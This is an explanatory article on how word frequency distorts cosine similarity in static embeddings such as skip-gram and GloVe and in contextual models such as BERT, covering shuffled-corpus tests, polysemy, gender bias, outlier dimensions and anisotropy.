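Under Levy and Goldberg's formula the ideal dot product is the pair's PMI minus log k, and in a shuffled corpus the PMI of every pair is close to zero. Oyama and colleagues write the same relation in a form that allows for the way word2vec draws its negative samples. If p(c) is the share of neighbour c in the corpus and q(c) is its chance of being drawn as a negative sample, then in a very long shuffled corpus

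w · c = log [ p(c) / q(c) ] − log k

The word w doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the ideal dot product depends only on the neighbour. Using the same vector for every word in the vocabulary would satisfy the formula perfectly, and the cosine between any two words would be 1.

A real corpus is finite, so a word's frequency limits how many neighbours it has. With a window of ten words on each side, a word that occurs 100 times has at most 2,000 neighbours, and a word that occurs a million times has up to 20 million. The frequent word's neighbours are a nearly perfect sample of the whole corpus, so its vector ends up close to the shared vector. Training fits the rare word's vector to the accidental gaps and repeats in its small sample of neighbours.

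A simplified model shows what this does to cosines. Suppose that each word's vector is the shared vector plus noise in a random direction, and that the squared length of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of occurrences. Suppose also that the noise is as long as the shared vector for a word that occurs 1,000 times. That choice is arbitrary, but it gives these average cosines:

| Occurrences | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
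|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Frequent words look similar to each other and rare words look unrelated, as in the skip-gram heatmap for the shuffled corpus. Wilson and Schakel's meaningless word VOID showed the same pattern. Its frequent versions shared a direction, but its rare versions did not.

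All words in a shuffled corpus have the same expected contexts, so their embeddings should all be equally, and highly, similar. In a sense, the high scores for frequent words are therefore correct, and the error is in the low scores for rare words.

The model also implies that a rare word is closer to the most common words than to other rare words, so the same few common words should be near neighbours of almost every word. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) reports hubs of this kind. Quigley trained embeddings on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia and on three shuffled copies, and linked each of 2,000 sampled words to its 15 nearest neighbours. In skip-gram vectors from the shuffled text, the most connected word was linked to about 900 others, compared with 74 for the ordinary text. However, Gong and colleagues found that rare words in ordinary text have mostly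 rare neighbours, the opposite of what the model implies, so noise around a shared vector can't explain every frequency effect.

GloVe needs a different explanation because it trains only on pairs that occur. In shuffled text, the logarithm of a pair's expected count is a constant plus a term for each word's frequency, which the bias terms could fit exactly. But if two rare words are expected to co-occur 0.001 times and happen to co-occur once, GloVe trains on a count of 1 and never trains on the many similar pairs that didn't co-occur. The counts it fits are therefore too high for rare pairs and about right for common ones, and separate bias terms for each word can't correct for this. The vectors probably fit the remainder, which depends on frequency.

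Quigley's results are consistent with this. The participation ratio estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. It was 256 out of a possible 300 for skip-gram on shuffled text, once the average vector had been subtracted, and only 11 for GloVe. Quigley suggests that the GloVe vectors lie along a curve ordered by frequency but hasn't yet checked this. Such a curve would put words of similar frequency close together, which matches GloVe's heatmap for ordinary text.

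### What frequency has to do with meaning

The opposing argument is that a word's frequency is related to its meaning and grammatical role. General terms tend to be more common than specific ones. Oyama and colleagues used four collections of word pairs in which one word names a category and the other a member of it, such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat. By their counts, the general word was more frequent in 5,503 of 8,158 pairs, or 67%. Frequency is also related to part of speech, because the most common words are nearly all grammatical ones. A method that placed "of" near "but" and far from "muscles" would reflect a real difference in use.

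Oyama and colleagues argue that vector length also reflects something real about language, because it increases with KL(w), which measures how distinctive a word's contexts are. But having few neighbours also inflates a rare word's KL(w).

They used shuffling to separate the real part from the inflated part. In an infinitely long shuffled corpus, KL(w) would be zero for every word, so any value above zero in a finite shuffled corpus comes from the size of the sample. They shuffled their Wikipedia corpus ten times, averaged KL(w) for each word, and subtracted the average from the word's original value. Retraining the vectors on every shuffled copy would have taken too long, so they corrected squared length by grouping words of similar frequency and subtracting the value at each group's third percentile.

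Length became more useful after the subtraction, whereas nothing useful would have remained if it reflected only frequency. One test measured how well it separated proper nouns from verbs, scored by the chance that a random proper noun has a higher value than a random verb. The correction raised this score from 0.656 to 0.842 for squared length and from 0.651 to 0.826 for KL(w).

In another test, they predicted that the word with the shorter vector was the more general one. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would get 50%.

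| Measure | General word is more common | General word is rarer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Squared length | 94.1 | 24.9 | 59.5 |
| Squared length, corrected | 75.9 | 61.8 | 68.8 |

Before the correction, squared length mostly reflected word frequency, and it was wrong about three-quarters of the time when the general word was the rarer one. After the correction, accuracy was well above chance in both groups. The vectors therefore contain real information about how general a word is, and frequency distortion hides part of it.

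This defence concerns the length of the vectors, which cosine similarity ignores, but the same theory also has a consequence for direction. It includes a reference vector for a word whose contexts are exactly average, which Oyama and colleagues estimated from the vectors of "the", "of" and "and". Any word with nearly average contexts has a vector near this reference, so two such words have a high cosine. The reference vector has the same formula as the shared vector in shuffled text. Frequent words have vectors near it in shuffled text because shuffling makes their contexts average, whereas the contexts of "the" are already close to average in ordinary text.

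Whether the high cosine between "the" and "of" is an artefact therefore depends on what the score is used for. It accurately describes the two words' contexts, but it is misleading as a measure of meaning because it reflects only that neither word helps much in predicting its neighbours.

### How much of the pattern is artefact in ordinary text

Valentini and colleagues conclude that the frequency patterns are an artefact of the embeddings, not the result of associations in the text. Their experiment shows that the methods can create a dependence on frequency when there is no meaning to find. It doesn't show how much of the pattern in ordinary text arises this way. Subtracting one heatmap from the other wouldn't give that share, because in ordinary text each word has its own targets to fit, and these compete with the shared direction for the same 300 numbers.

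Quigley comes closest to measuring a share, although for the shape of the vector set rather than for similarity scores. One measure was local dimension, which estimates how many directions a word's 20 nearest neighbours spread into. Quigley compared the vectors with random points that had the same mean and covariance. Skip-gram vectors from ordinary Wikipedia text had a local dimension of 27, against 61 for the random points, so neighbouring words spread into far fewer directions than chance would produce. With shuffled text the figures were 71 and 76, which left only 13% of the original gap. For GloVe, shuffling removed the gap altogether, so the fine arrangement of neighbours depended mostly on real co-occurrence.

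Two other estimates of dimension, which look at much larger distances, gave the opposite result. Skip-gram and GloVe both kept 87% or more of the gap after shuffling. The broad layout of the vectors, unlike the neighbourhoods, seems to depend largely on frequency and the training set-up. Lists of nearest neighbours are therefore probably more reliable than average cosines between distant words, though Quigley didn't test either. The results also come from one slice of Wikipedia, with one model per method on the ordinary text and three shuffled copies.

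Even a high surviving share may not mean that the original pattern was an artefact. Quigley also measured how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap. Skip-gram vectors from ordinary text had more overlap than the matching random points, and vectors from shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess. But the overlap in the shuffled version came from the hubs, while the ordinary version had few hubs and its overlap was spread across the whole vocabulary. The source of the original excess is therefore still unknown.

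Some patterns depend on both the training method and the language. Quigley found a dense cluster of function words and numerals in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. GloVe vectors trained on a different corpus had a similar cluster of high-frequency words. Skip-gram vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text had none, which suggests that the cluster depends on GloVe. But it vanished when Quigley trained GloVe on shuffled text, so it can't come from frequency alone.

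## Can a word's frequent companions outweigh its meaning?

Shuffling a corpus preserves only its word frequencies. In ordinary text, each word also has regular companions, which can distort its vector if they are unusual or reflect only one of its meanings.

### Direct and indirect association

Skip-gram vectors contain both first-order association, between words that appear together, and second-order association, between words that appear in similar contexts. The dot product of a word vector and a context vector measures first-order association, because training fits it to the pair's PMI. The cosine of two word vectors mainly measures second-order association.

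*Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde, 2019) showed that skip-gram can also give two words similar vectors even when they have few neighbours in common, if those neighbours occur with the same words. In its example from a British corpus, "party" often follows "communist" but "government" rarely does, and the two nouns share few neighbours. However, "communist" and "British" both appear before words like "authorities", so their context vectors become similar. "Communist" then pulls "party" in a similar direction to the one in which "British" pulls "government".

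To test this, they invented three groups of words. Words in the first group had the same neighbours. Words in the second shared no neighbours, but their neighbours had the same neighbours. Words in the third shared neither neighbours nor neighbours of neighbours. The table gives the average cosine within each group for skip-gram and two count-based methods.

| Method | Same neighbours | Only neighbours' neighbours in common | Nothing in common |
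|---|---|---|---|
| PMI scores, negatives set to zero | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| PMI scores compressed by singular value decomposition | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Skip-gram | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Skip-gram gave a cosine of 1 to words that never shared a neighbour. This helps when text is scarce, because similar words may not have the same neighbours. It also means a pattern in the corpus can affect a word's vector through sentences that don't contain the word. The cosine of 0.21 for unrelated words probably comes from the shared direction that negative sampling gives all word vectors.

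### Choosing what counts as a neighbour

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram on English Wikipedia with three definitions of a neighbour. Two were based on distance, with one window of five words on each side and another of two. For the third, a parser paired each word with the words it was grammatically linked to, labelled by the type of link.

Their example is "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". With a window of two, the neighbours of "discovers" are "Australian", "scientist", "star" and "with". With grammatical links, its neighbours are "scientist" as the subject, "star" as the object and "telescope" through the preposition "with". This drops "Australian", which is merely nearby, and adds "telescope", which the window misses.

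The choice changed which words were closest to "Florida":

| Definition of a neighbour | Five nearest words to "Florida" |
|---|---|
| Window of five | Gainesville, Fla, Jacksonville, Tampa, Lauderdale |
| Window of two | Fla, Alabama, Gainesville, Tallahassee, Texas |
| Grammatical links | Texas, Louisiana, Georgia, California, Carolina |

For "Florida", the wide window mostly finds places in the state, which share its topics, while the grammatical links find other states, which have the same function in a sentence. Levy and Goldberg confirmed the pattern on WordSim-353, which includes both similar pairs and pairs that are only related. The grammatical vectors were best at ranking similar pairs first, and the window of five was worst. The order reversed when the task was to rank related pairs first. The grammatical vectors also did much worse on analogies.

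Word frequency also affects the context window. Word2vec has an option to skip some occurrences of common words, and it removes them before building the windows. A window of five words then covers more of the original text, and a word's nearest neighbors in the embedding space become more topical.

### Why opposites look alike

Changing the definition of a neighbour doesn't separate antonyms. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) explains that antonyms, like synonyms, can replace each other in a sentence. For example, "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" are equally ordinary sentences, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out, and the two adjectives have the same grammatical role.

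In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) examined GloVe vectors and found that the five words nearest to "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and that the word nearest to "east" was "west". A restaurant-booking system that used closeness between these vectors to recognise synonyms could send a customer who wanted a cheap meal to an expensive place. When the researchers pushed apart the vectors of words that a dictionary database lists as antonyms, GloVe's correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex rose from 0.41 to 0.52.

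*Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) reports that word2vec, GloVe and especially FastText vectors contain some information that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms. But cosine similarity combines all the dimensions into one number, so the many contexts that antonyms share can hide the few that differ.

### Words with several senses

A static embedding has one vector for "apple", although the word can mean a fruit or a company. Using a variant of the random-walk model, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) derives that a word's vector is approximately an average of the vectors in its contexts, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every word. The average is taken first over the words in each window of text that contains the word, and then over all those windows.

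If 90% of the windows are about the company and 10% are about the fruit, they contribute to the average in those proportions. Multiplying by a fixed matrix preserves the proportions, so

v(apple) ≈ 0.9 × v(company sense) + 0.1 × v(fruit sense)

where the vectors on the right are the ones training would produce if each sense had its own spelling. Suppose these two vectors have the same length and are at right angles. The length of the combined vector is then √(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.906 times the length of either one. Its cosine with the company sense is 0.9/0.906 = 0.99, and its cosine with the fruit sense is 0.1/0.906 = 0.11. Even if the vector for "pear" pointed exactly along the fruit sense, "apple" and "pear" would look almost unrelated. With an even split, both cosines would be 0.71.

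Arora and colleagues tested the formula by choosing random pairs of unrelated words and replacing every occurrence of either word with a single made-up word. They trained the made-up word's vector while holding the other words' vectors fixed, then compared it with the weighted sum of the two original vectors. For GloVe, the average cosine between the predicted and trained vectors was 0.91 with 10 or 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. A cosine of 0.91 is an angle of about 24 degrees, so the formula is a good approximation but not exact.

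Unlike randomly merged words, the senses of a real word are often related. To test real senses, the team built sense vectors from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and measured how close each word's vector was to the space that its sense vectors span. The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe and 0.73 for skip-gram. It would be about 0.1 for a random vector and three senses, but vectors built from English sentences probably share some directions, which would raise the chance level. The test doesn't check the frequency weights.

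Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, tested the weights more directly. They used Wikipedia links to label nouns with 34 broad classes, such as food and organization, and trained a separate skip-gram vector for each class of a word. They then combined these vectors into one per word, either weighting them by frequency or counting them equally. A neural network tried to identify all of a word's classes from its single vector. With 300 dimensions, it got these F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

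| Vector for each word | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Sum of sense vectors, weighted by frequency | 0.752 |
| Ordinary skip-gram vector | 0.787 |
| Sum of sense vectors, equally weighted | 0.832 |

A single vector can hold several senses of a word, and much of the loss of rare senses comes from weighting senses by frequency. Ordinary training seems to preserve rare senses slightly better than a frequency-weighted sum does, but worse than equal weighting. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that this loss did little harm on five standard language tasks, which mostly depend on common senses. It would matter more to a historian studying a rare sense.

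### The gender direction

Words with multiple senses also make gender harder to measure in vectors. "Man" can be an exclamation, a verb or a word for all of humanity, so the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" reflects more than gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, therefore used ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and applied principal component analysis to the ten differences. A single direction, which they called the gender direction, explained most of the variation, far more than a single direction would for ten random vectors. A word's cosine with the gender direction measures how strongly the word leans female or male.

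In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, occupations can be placed on an axis defined by the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". The occupations closest to "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those closest to "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". Ten American crowd workers rated whether each occupation was stereotypically male or female, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the axis. The positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages had a correlation of 0.81 with those in the news vectors, so the pattern doesn't depend on one corpus or training method.

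The average effect is small. The absolute cosine between 327 occupations and the gender direction averaged 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for random directions in 300 dimensions. Bolukbasi and colleagues take the 0.08 as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but the ranking of occupations is stronger evidence for this.

"Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender mainly when it is unexpected. Counting only such pairs would suggest that nurses are typically male. The vector for "nurse" is nevertheless closer to "female" than to "male". Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to second-order association, the similarity between the other words that appear near "nurse" and those that appear near "female".

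In some languages, grammar gives words misleading companions. The German word for fork (*die Gabel*) is feminine and the word for spoon (*der Löffel*) is masculine, so they appear with the same articles and pronouns as words for women and men, respectively, though neither object has anything to do with gender. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) compared two associations in CBOW vectors. One linked the grammatical gender of everyday object nouns to male and female words, and the other linked men to careers and women to family. The grammatical association was stronger.

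### Tracing a bias to particular articles

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) asked which documents produce a measured stereotype. They defined a document's contribution as the bias of vectors trained on the whole corpus minus the bias of vectors trained without that document. Their main corpus had about 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, far too many to retrain GloVe without each one in turn.

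The researchers estimated how much each article contributed to the bias. If GloVe's context vectors and bias terms stay fixed, each word's vector depends only on its own co-occurrence counts. The researchers could therefore subtract one article's counts and calculate approximately how the vector would change. They measured bias with WEAT, which compared how closely science words and arts words were associated with male and female words. A positive score meant that science words were more closely associated with male words than arts words were, and the full corpus scored 1.14.

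They checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining. Removing the 1,000 articles that most increased the score, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the score's sign. Removing the 10,000 most influential articles, which the team had chosen using GloVe, also reduced the word2vec score from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant change in accuracy on analogies. In a smaller corpus from Simple English Wikipedia, removing 10 of 29,344 articles reduced the GloVe score by 40%. Removing 10 articles chosen by a simpler method based on PMI reduced it by only 4%.

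Only two of the 36 random sets produced a significantly different score when removed, about as many as chance alone would give, compared with 38 of the 40 targeted sets.

Many of the influential articles affected the score in intuitive ways. Obituaries of male astronomers increased it, while "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduced it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words on the test's lists, only synonyms, so their effect must have come through indirect association.

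The size of the reversal partly reflects word frequency. Many influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. The rarer a test word was, the more its position changed when articles were removed (r² = 0.83 with the logarithm of frequency). WEAT gives each word in a list equal weight, so a few articles can change the score by moving a few rare words. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that all the newspaper's stereotypes were in 0.07% of its articles.

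### Errors or accurate records?

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who introduced WEAT in 2017, concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019). The stability under random removals and the agreement between news and web vectors support this view. Associations that were only training noise should differ more between corpora.

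Word vectors that accurately record which words appear together can still do harm when software uses them. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science students that returns two pages, identical except that one student is called John and the other Mary. If the vectors place male names closer to computing terms, the search engine ranks John's page higher.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) tested whether the vectors also exaggerate gender associations in the corpus. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, they used the link between skip-gram's dot products and PMI to calculate how gendered each word should be, given the corpus, and compared this with the trained vectors. On average, skip-gram made most words no more gendered than they were in the text, but it strengthened the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse" and for words that are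 gendered by definition, such as "queen".

The comparison uses co-occurrence counts as the standard, but the counts alone can't show whether the stronger association for "nurse" is an error. Phrases like "male nurse" make the counts understate the link between nursing and women, so a vector with a stronger link could be exaggerating a stereotype or correcting for what writers leave unsaid.

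## Do contextual language models show the same distortion?

A contextual model such as BERT computes a new vector each time a word appears, so "carry" has one vector in a sentence about camping gear and another in a sentence about sound over water. BERT learned to do this from Wikipedia and a collection of books, where word frequencies are as uneven as in other text. Frequency affects BERT's similarity scores too, but while static embeddings make frequent words look too similar, BERT makes them look less similar than people judge them to be.

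### Lower scores for common words

In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) measured the effect with Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. Each pair is labeled by whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For 5,423 pairs, they computed the cosine between the word's two BERT vectors and estimated how often the word occurs in BERT's training text.

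They analysed the same-meaning pairs and the different-meaning pairs separately, so that a trend within either group couldn't come from the labels. In both groups, the cosine fell as frequency rose, even after they controlled for the word's number of dictionary senses, whether it was a noun or a verb, and whether it had the same form in both sentences. Each doubling of frequency lowered the cosine by about 0.010 for same-meaning pairs and 0.013 for different-meaning pairs. Among same-meaning pairs, the cosine for a word that occurs a million times is therefore about 0.1 lower than for one that occurs a thousand times.

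To compare cosine scores with human judgement, they counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on the training pairs. This rule matched the human labels on 66% of a separate set of pairs. They then sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by frequency. In the most frequent group, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8.

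WiC has only two labels and always compares a word with itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a second test on pairs that crowd workers had rated for similarity from 1 to 10, including pairs of different words such as "dance" and "sing". With the ratings and the number of senses held constant, doubling the frequency of both words lowered the cosine by 0.008 across 1,406 pairs of different words and by 0.016 across 214 pairs that repeated the same word.

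### How widely a word's vectors spread

A contextual model gives a word a different vector in each context, so frequency could affect how far apart those vectors are. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues computed BERT vectors from ten Wikipedia sentences containing the word and found the smallest sphere that would hold all ten. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

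Common words also tend to have more senses, which would spread out their vectors. Among 1,253 words from WiC, frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius and the number of senses alone explained 45%. Together they explained 58%, so frequency still matters after accounting for the number of senses.

The paper gives a two-dimensional argument for why a wider spread would lower cosine similarity. One word's vector w is an arrow, and another word's vectors fill a disc that just touches the line through w. If the disc has radius r and its centre is at distance d from the origin, its vectors make angles with w ranging from 0 to 2 arcsin(r/d). Suppose people see two uses as similar when the cosine is at least 0.8, an angle of up to 37 degrees. With r/d = 0.3, the angles reach only 35 degrees, so all the vectors in the disc count as similar to w. With r/d = 0.6, they reach 74 degrees,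 and only the vectors in the half of the disc nearer to w count as similar.

This argument works only if the disc keeps touching the line as it grows, which turns its centre away from w. If the centre stayed where it was and only the radius doubled, about a sixth of the vectors would fail instead of half. The argument is also only two-dimensional, while BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. Zhou and colleagues add that the argument doesn't explain why a frequent word is less similar to itself across contexts, because that depends on how the vectors are distributed inside the sphere. Every WiC pair compares a word with itself in two contexts, so the gap between 54% and 25% still needs another explanation.

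A simple model may explain why a frequent word's vectors in BERT are less similar to each other across contexts. Suppose each of a word's vectors is the sum of a fixed centre of length c and a deviation of length s in a random direction. In 768 dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so the cosine between two of the word's vectors is about c²/(c² + s²). It is 0.8 when s is half of c, and 0.5 when the two are equal. A larger s therefore lowers the cosine unless c grows in proportion. Frequent words do have longer vectors in BERT, but their lower cosines suggest that s grows faster than c as frequency increases.

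### Why the two errors run in opposite directions

The same model, a centre plus a deviation, describes static embeddings trained on shuffled text. There the deviation was sampling noise, which averaged out for frequent words and left their vectors close together. In BERT, the deviation mostly reflects the sentence, and it doesn't average out because each occurrence keeps its own vector. A common word's vectors also spread further than a rare word's because the common word appears in more kinds of sentences and BERT has had more training in distinguishing them.

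This explanation is only an inference, since the two sets of experiments differ in more than model type. The static heatmaps show random word pairs with no human ratings, while Zhou and colleagues compared pairs that people had rated. Still, a correction that lowers the scores of frequent words may help with static vectors but would probably make BERT's scores worse.

### Rescaling the score by frequency

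Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, proposed a correction for BERT. They averaged each word's vectors over all its contexts and found that the average tends to be longer for more frequent words. The correlation with log frequency was 0.38 for ordinary words and 0.17 for stop words, which are grammatical words such as "the". They suspected that these longer vectors cause the low scores, because cosine similarity divides by the lengths. Their method shrinks the lengths of frequent words:

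cos_α(x, y) = x · y / [ ‖x‖ α(x) × ‖y‖ α(y) ]

α(w) = 1 + m × (b − log ψ(w))

Here ψ(w) is the number of times word w occurs in a corpus of books, and m and b are constants, which take separate values for stop words. An automated search chose the constants that classified the WiC training pairs most accurately. For ordinary words, m is 0.00427 and b is 4.821. If the logarithm is natural, a word with a million occurrences has an α of 0.96, which raises the similarity between two of its uses by about 8%. A score of 0.52 becomes 0.56, which is above the search's cutoff of 0.545 for "same meaning".

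On the training pairs, cosine similarity fell as frequency rose, and the correction made this slope 52% less steep for same-meaning pairs and 57% less steep for the others. On separate pairs, recall (the share of same-meaning pairs that the method found) rose from 0.75 to 0.84, while precision (the share of its "same meaning" answers that were correct) fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

These figures support a weaker claim than Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues' conclusion that the method solves the problem. If half of the separate pairs have the same meaning, as in WiC overall, accuracy fell slightly, from about 66% to 65%. Lowering the cutoff would also raise recall and reduce precision. The better evidence is that the gap between the scores and human judgement narrowed in the most frequent tenth of pairs, while it hardly changed in the rarest groups. The tests covered one model, one language and one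 dataset.

The length-based explanation can't be right as it stands, because cosine similarity ignores length. The paper suggests that the dot product might stay stable while the lengths grow, but this requires the angle between the vectors to widen, and the paper doesn't explain why it would. The method in effect multiplies the cosine by a number that depends on word frequency, and would do so even if every vector had the same length. The result is no longer a cosine, since a very frequent word's vector can score above 1 when compared with itself.

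Zhou and colleagues had already tried adding frequency as a linear correction. They predicted the crowd workers' ratings from the cosine, the number of senses and whether the two words were the same, which explained 44.3% of the variation. Adding the logarithm of frequency raised this to only 44.6%, although the correction had the expected sign, with each doubling of frequency adding 0.076 points to the predicted rating. They concluded that a linear correction isn't enough. The discounting method is close to linear in log frequency over the usual range, so its modest results are not surprising.

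### A few dimensions with very large values

Frequency also affects individual dimensions of contextual vectors. An entry ten times larger than usual adds as much to a vector's squared length as a hundred ordinary entries, so a few such dimensions can dominate the cosine between two vectors. *BERT Busters* (2021) found these outlier dimensions in ten transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT. Transformers use an operation called attention, which lets each token's vector draw on the others.

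Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied two outlier dimensions in BERT. Setting the 48 parameters behind these dimensions to zero, out of 110 million in the model, cut accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random dimensions had no effect. When BERT read Wikipedia text, the size of a token's entries in the outlier dimensions correlated with the token's frequency much more strongly than in random dimensions. The correlation was strongest in the early layers for one dimension and in the middle layers for the other. RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, had the same two kinds of outlier.

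Puccetti and colleagues attribute outlier dimensions to uneven token counts in the training text. In support, they found no outliers in a protein model and a speech model, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found them in a vision model, where disabling two dimensions lowered accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%. Images have no word frequencies, so word frequency can't be the only cause. The evidence from text is also only correlational, since nobody changed the token frequencies and retrained the model.

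Tests on newer models show more clearly what the dimensions do. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions in the last layer that had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They set these dimensions to zero and had each model predict the next token. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

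| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens predicted without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
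| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |

Without their outlier dimensions, the first three models predicted common tokens less often and a wider range of tokens overall. When the researchers kept Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions and set the other 5,084 to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens across 50,000 passages, and predicted "the" for 15,272 of them. OPT and Gemma have few outliers and hardly depend on them.

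The model's output table has one vector per token, and the model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the last layer with that token's vector. Frequent tokens tend to have entries in the outlier dimensions that raise their scores in almost every context. When the context calls for a rarer token, the combined effect of the other dimensions can outweigh this boost. Favoring frequent tokens is a sensible default, since "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct next tokens. A similar bias may carry over to reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that most of the ten reward models it tested gave higher scores to more common words, although controlling for how positive the words were weakened the effect for some prompts.

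The two studies disagree about what happens when a model's outliers are disabled. BERT predicted frequent tokens more often when Puccetti and colleagues did this, while most of the newer models predicted them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the models, since BERT fills in missing words and the newer models predict the next one, or from the two teams' different definitions of an outlier. Neither study measured the effect on cosine similarity, but large values that keep the same sign across most inputs would raise the cosine between almost any two vectors in the same layer.

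### Are transformers anisotropic without rare words?

One explanation for the anisotropy of models such as GPT-2 is that training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in much the same direction at nearly every step, and the other vectors then drift as well. Each step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others, and a rare token is almost never the correct one. Negative sampling does the same to rare words in skip-gram.

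Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens explain anisotropy by examining models that have none. Judging by average cosine, all the transformers that read text one character or byte at a time were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predicted only characters or bytes seemed to be the most anisotropic. In the speech transformers they tested, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Two of the four vision transformers were exceptions: MiT seemed isotropic, and ViT had a low average cosine in every layer. Most of the convolutional networks they tested, which process images without attention, were isotropic.

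Some researchers suggest that attention itself is responsible. A transformer calculates how much one token draws on another from the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. As a BERT model trained, its average query and average key drifted along the same line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. The drift made the dot products larger in magnitude, which let attention concentrate on a few tokens. Even an untrained block with random weights made its inputs slightly more similar to each other.

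These results show that anisotropy doesn't require rare words, though rare words may still add to it. The evidence about drift comes from a single BERT training run, because saved copies of the speech and vision models weren't available. MiT shows that a transformer can avoid anisotropy. Anisotropy can also occur without outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues found none in the speech model wav2vec, which Godey and colleagues found to be anisotropic in every layer.

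Anisotropy also does not necessarily make vectors less useful. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the Llama language model that received different further training. Contrastive learning pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. The version trained this way on labelled matches was the most anisotropic, and the version trained this way without labels was the least. The labelled version still did best on most of the tests of word meaning. In the smaller Llama, both contrastive versions beat BERT on WiC when the classifier's only input was the cosine.

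### Token tables in recent models

The vectors in a language model's token table are static, so token frequency affects them more directly during training. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the distances between these vectors come to reflect frequency rank.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, tracked each token's vector across training checkpoints from three families of models. They skipped the early checkpoints, averaged each token's remaining vectors, and measured how far the vector typically was from that average. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens stayed closer to their averages, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In EuroBERT, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT differs because it learns by filling in masked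 words and because its developers balanced the languages in its training text.

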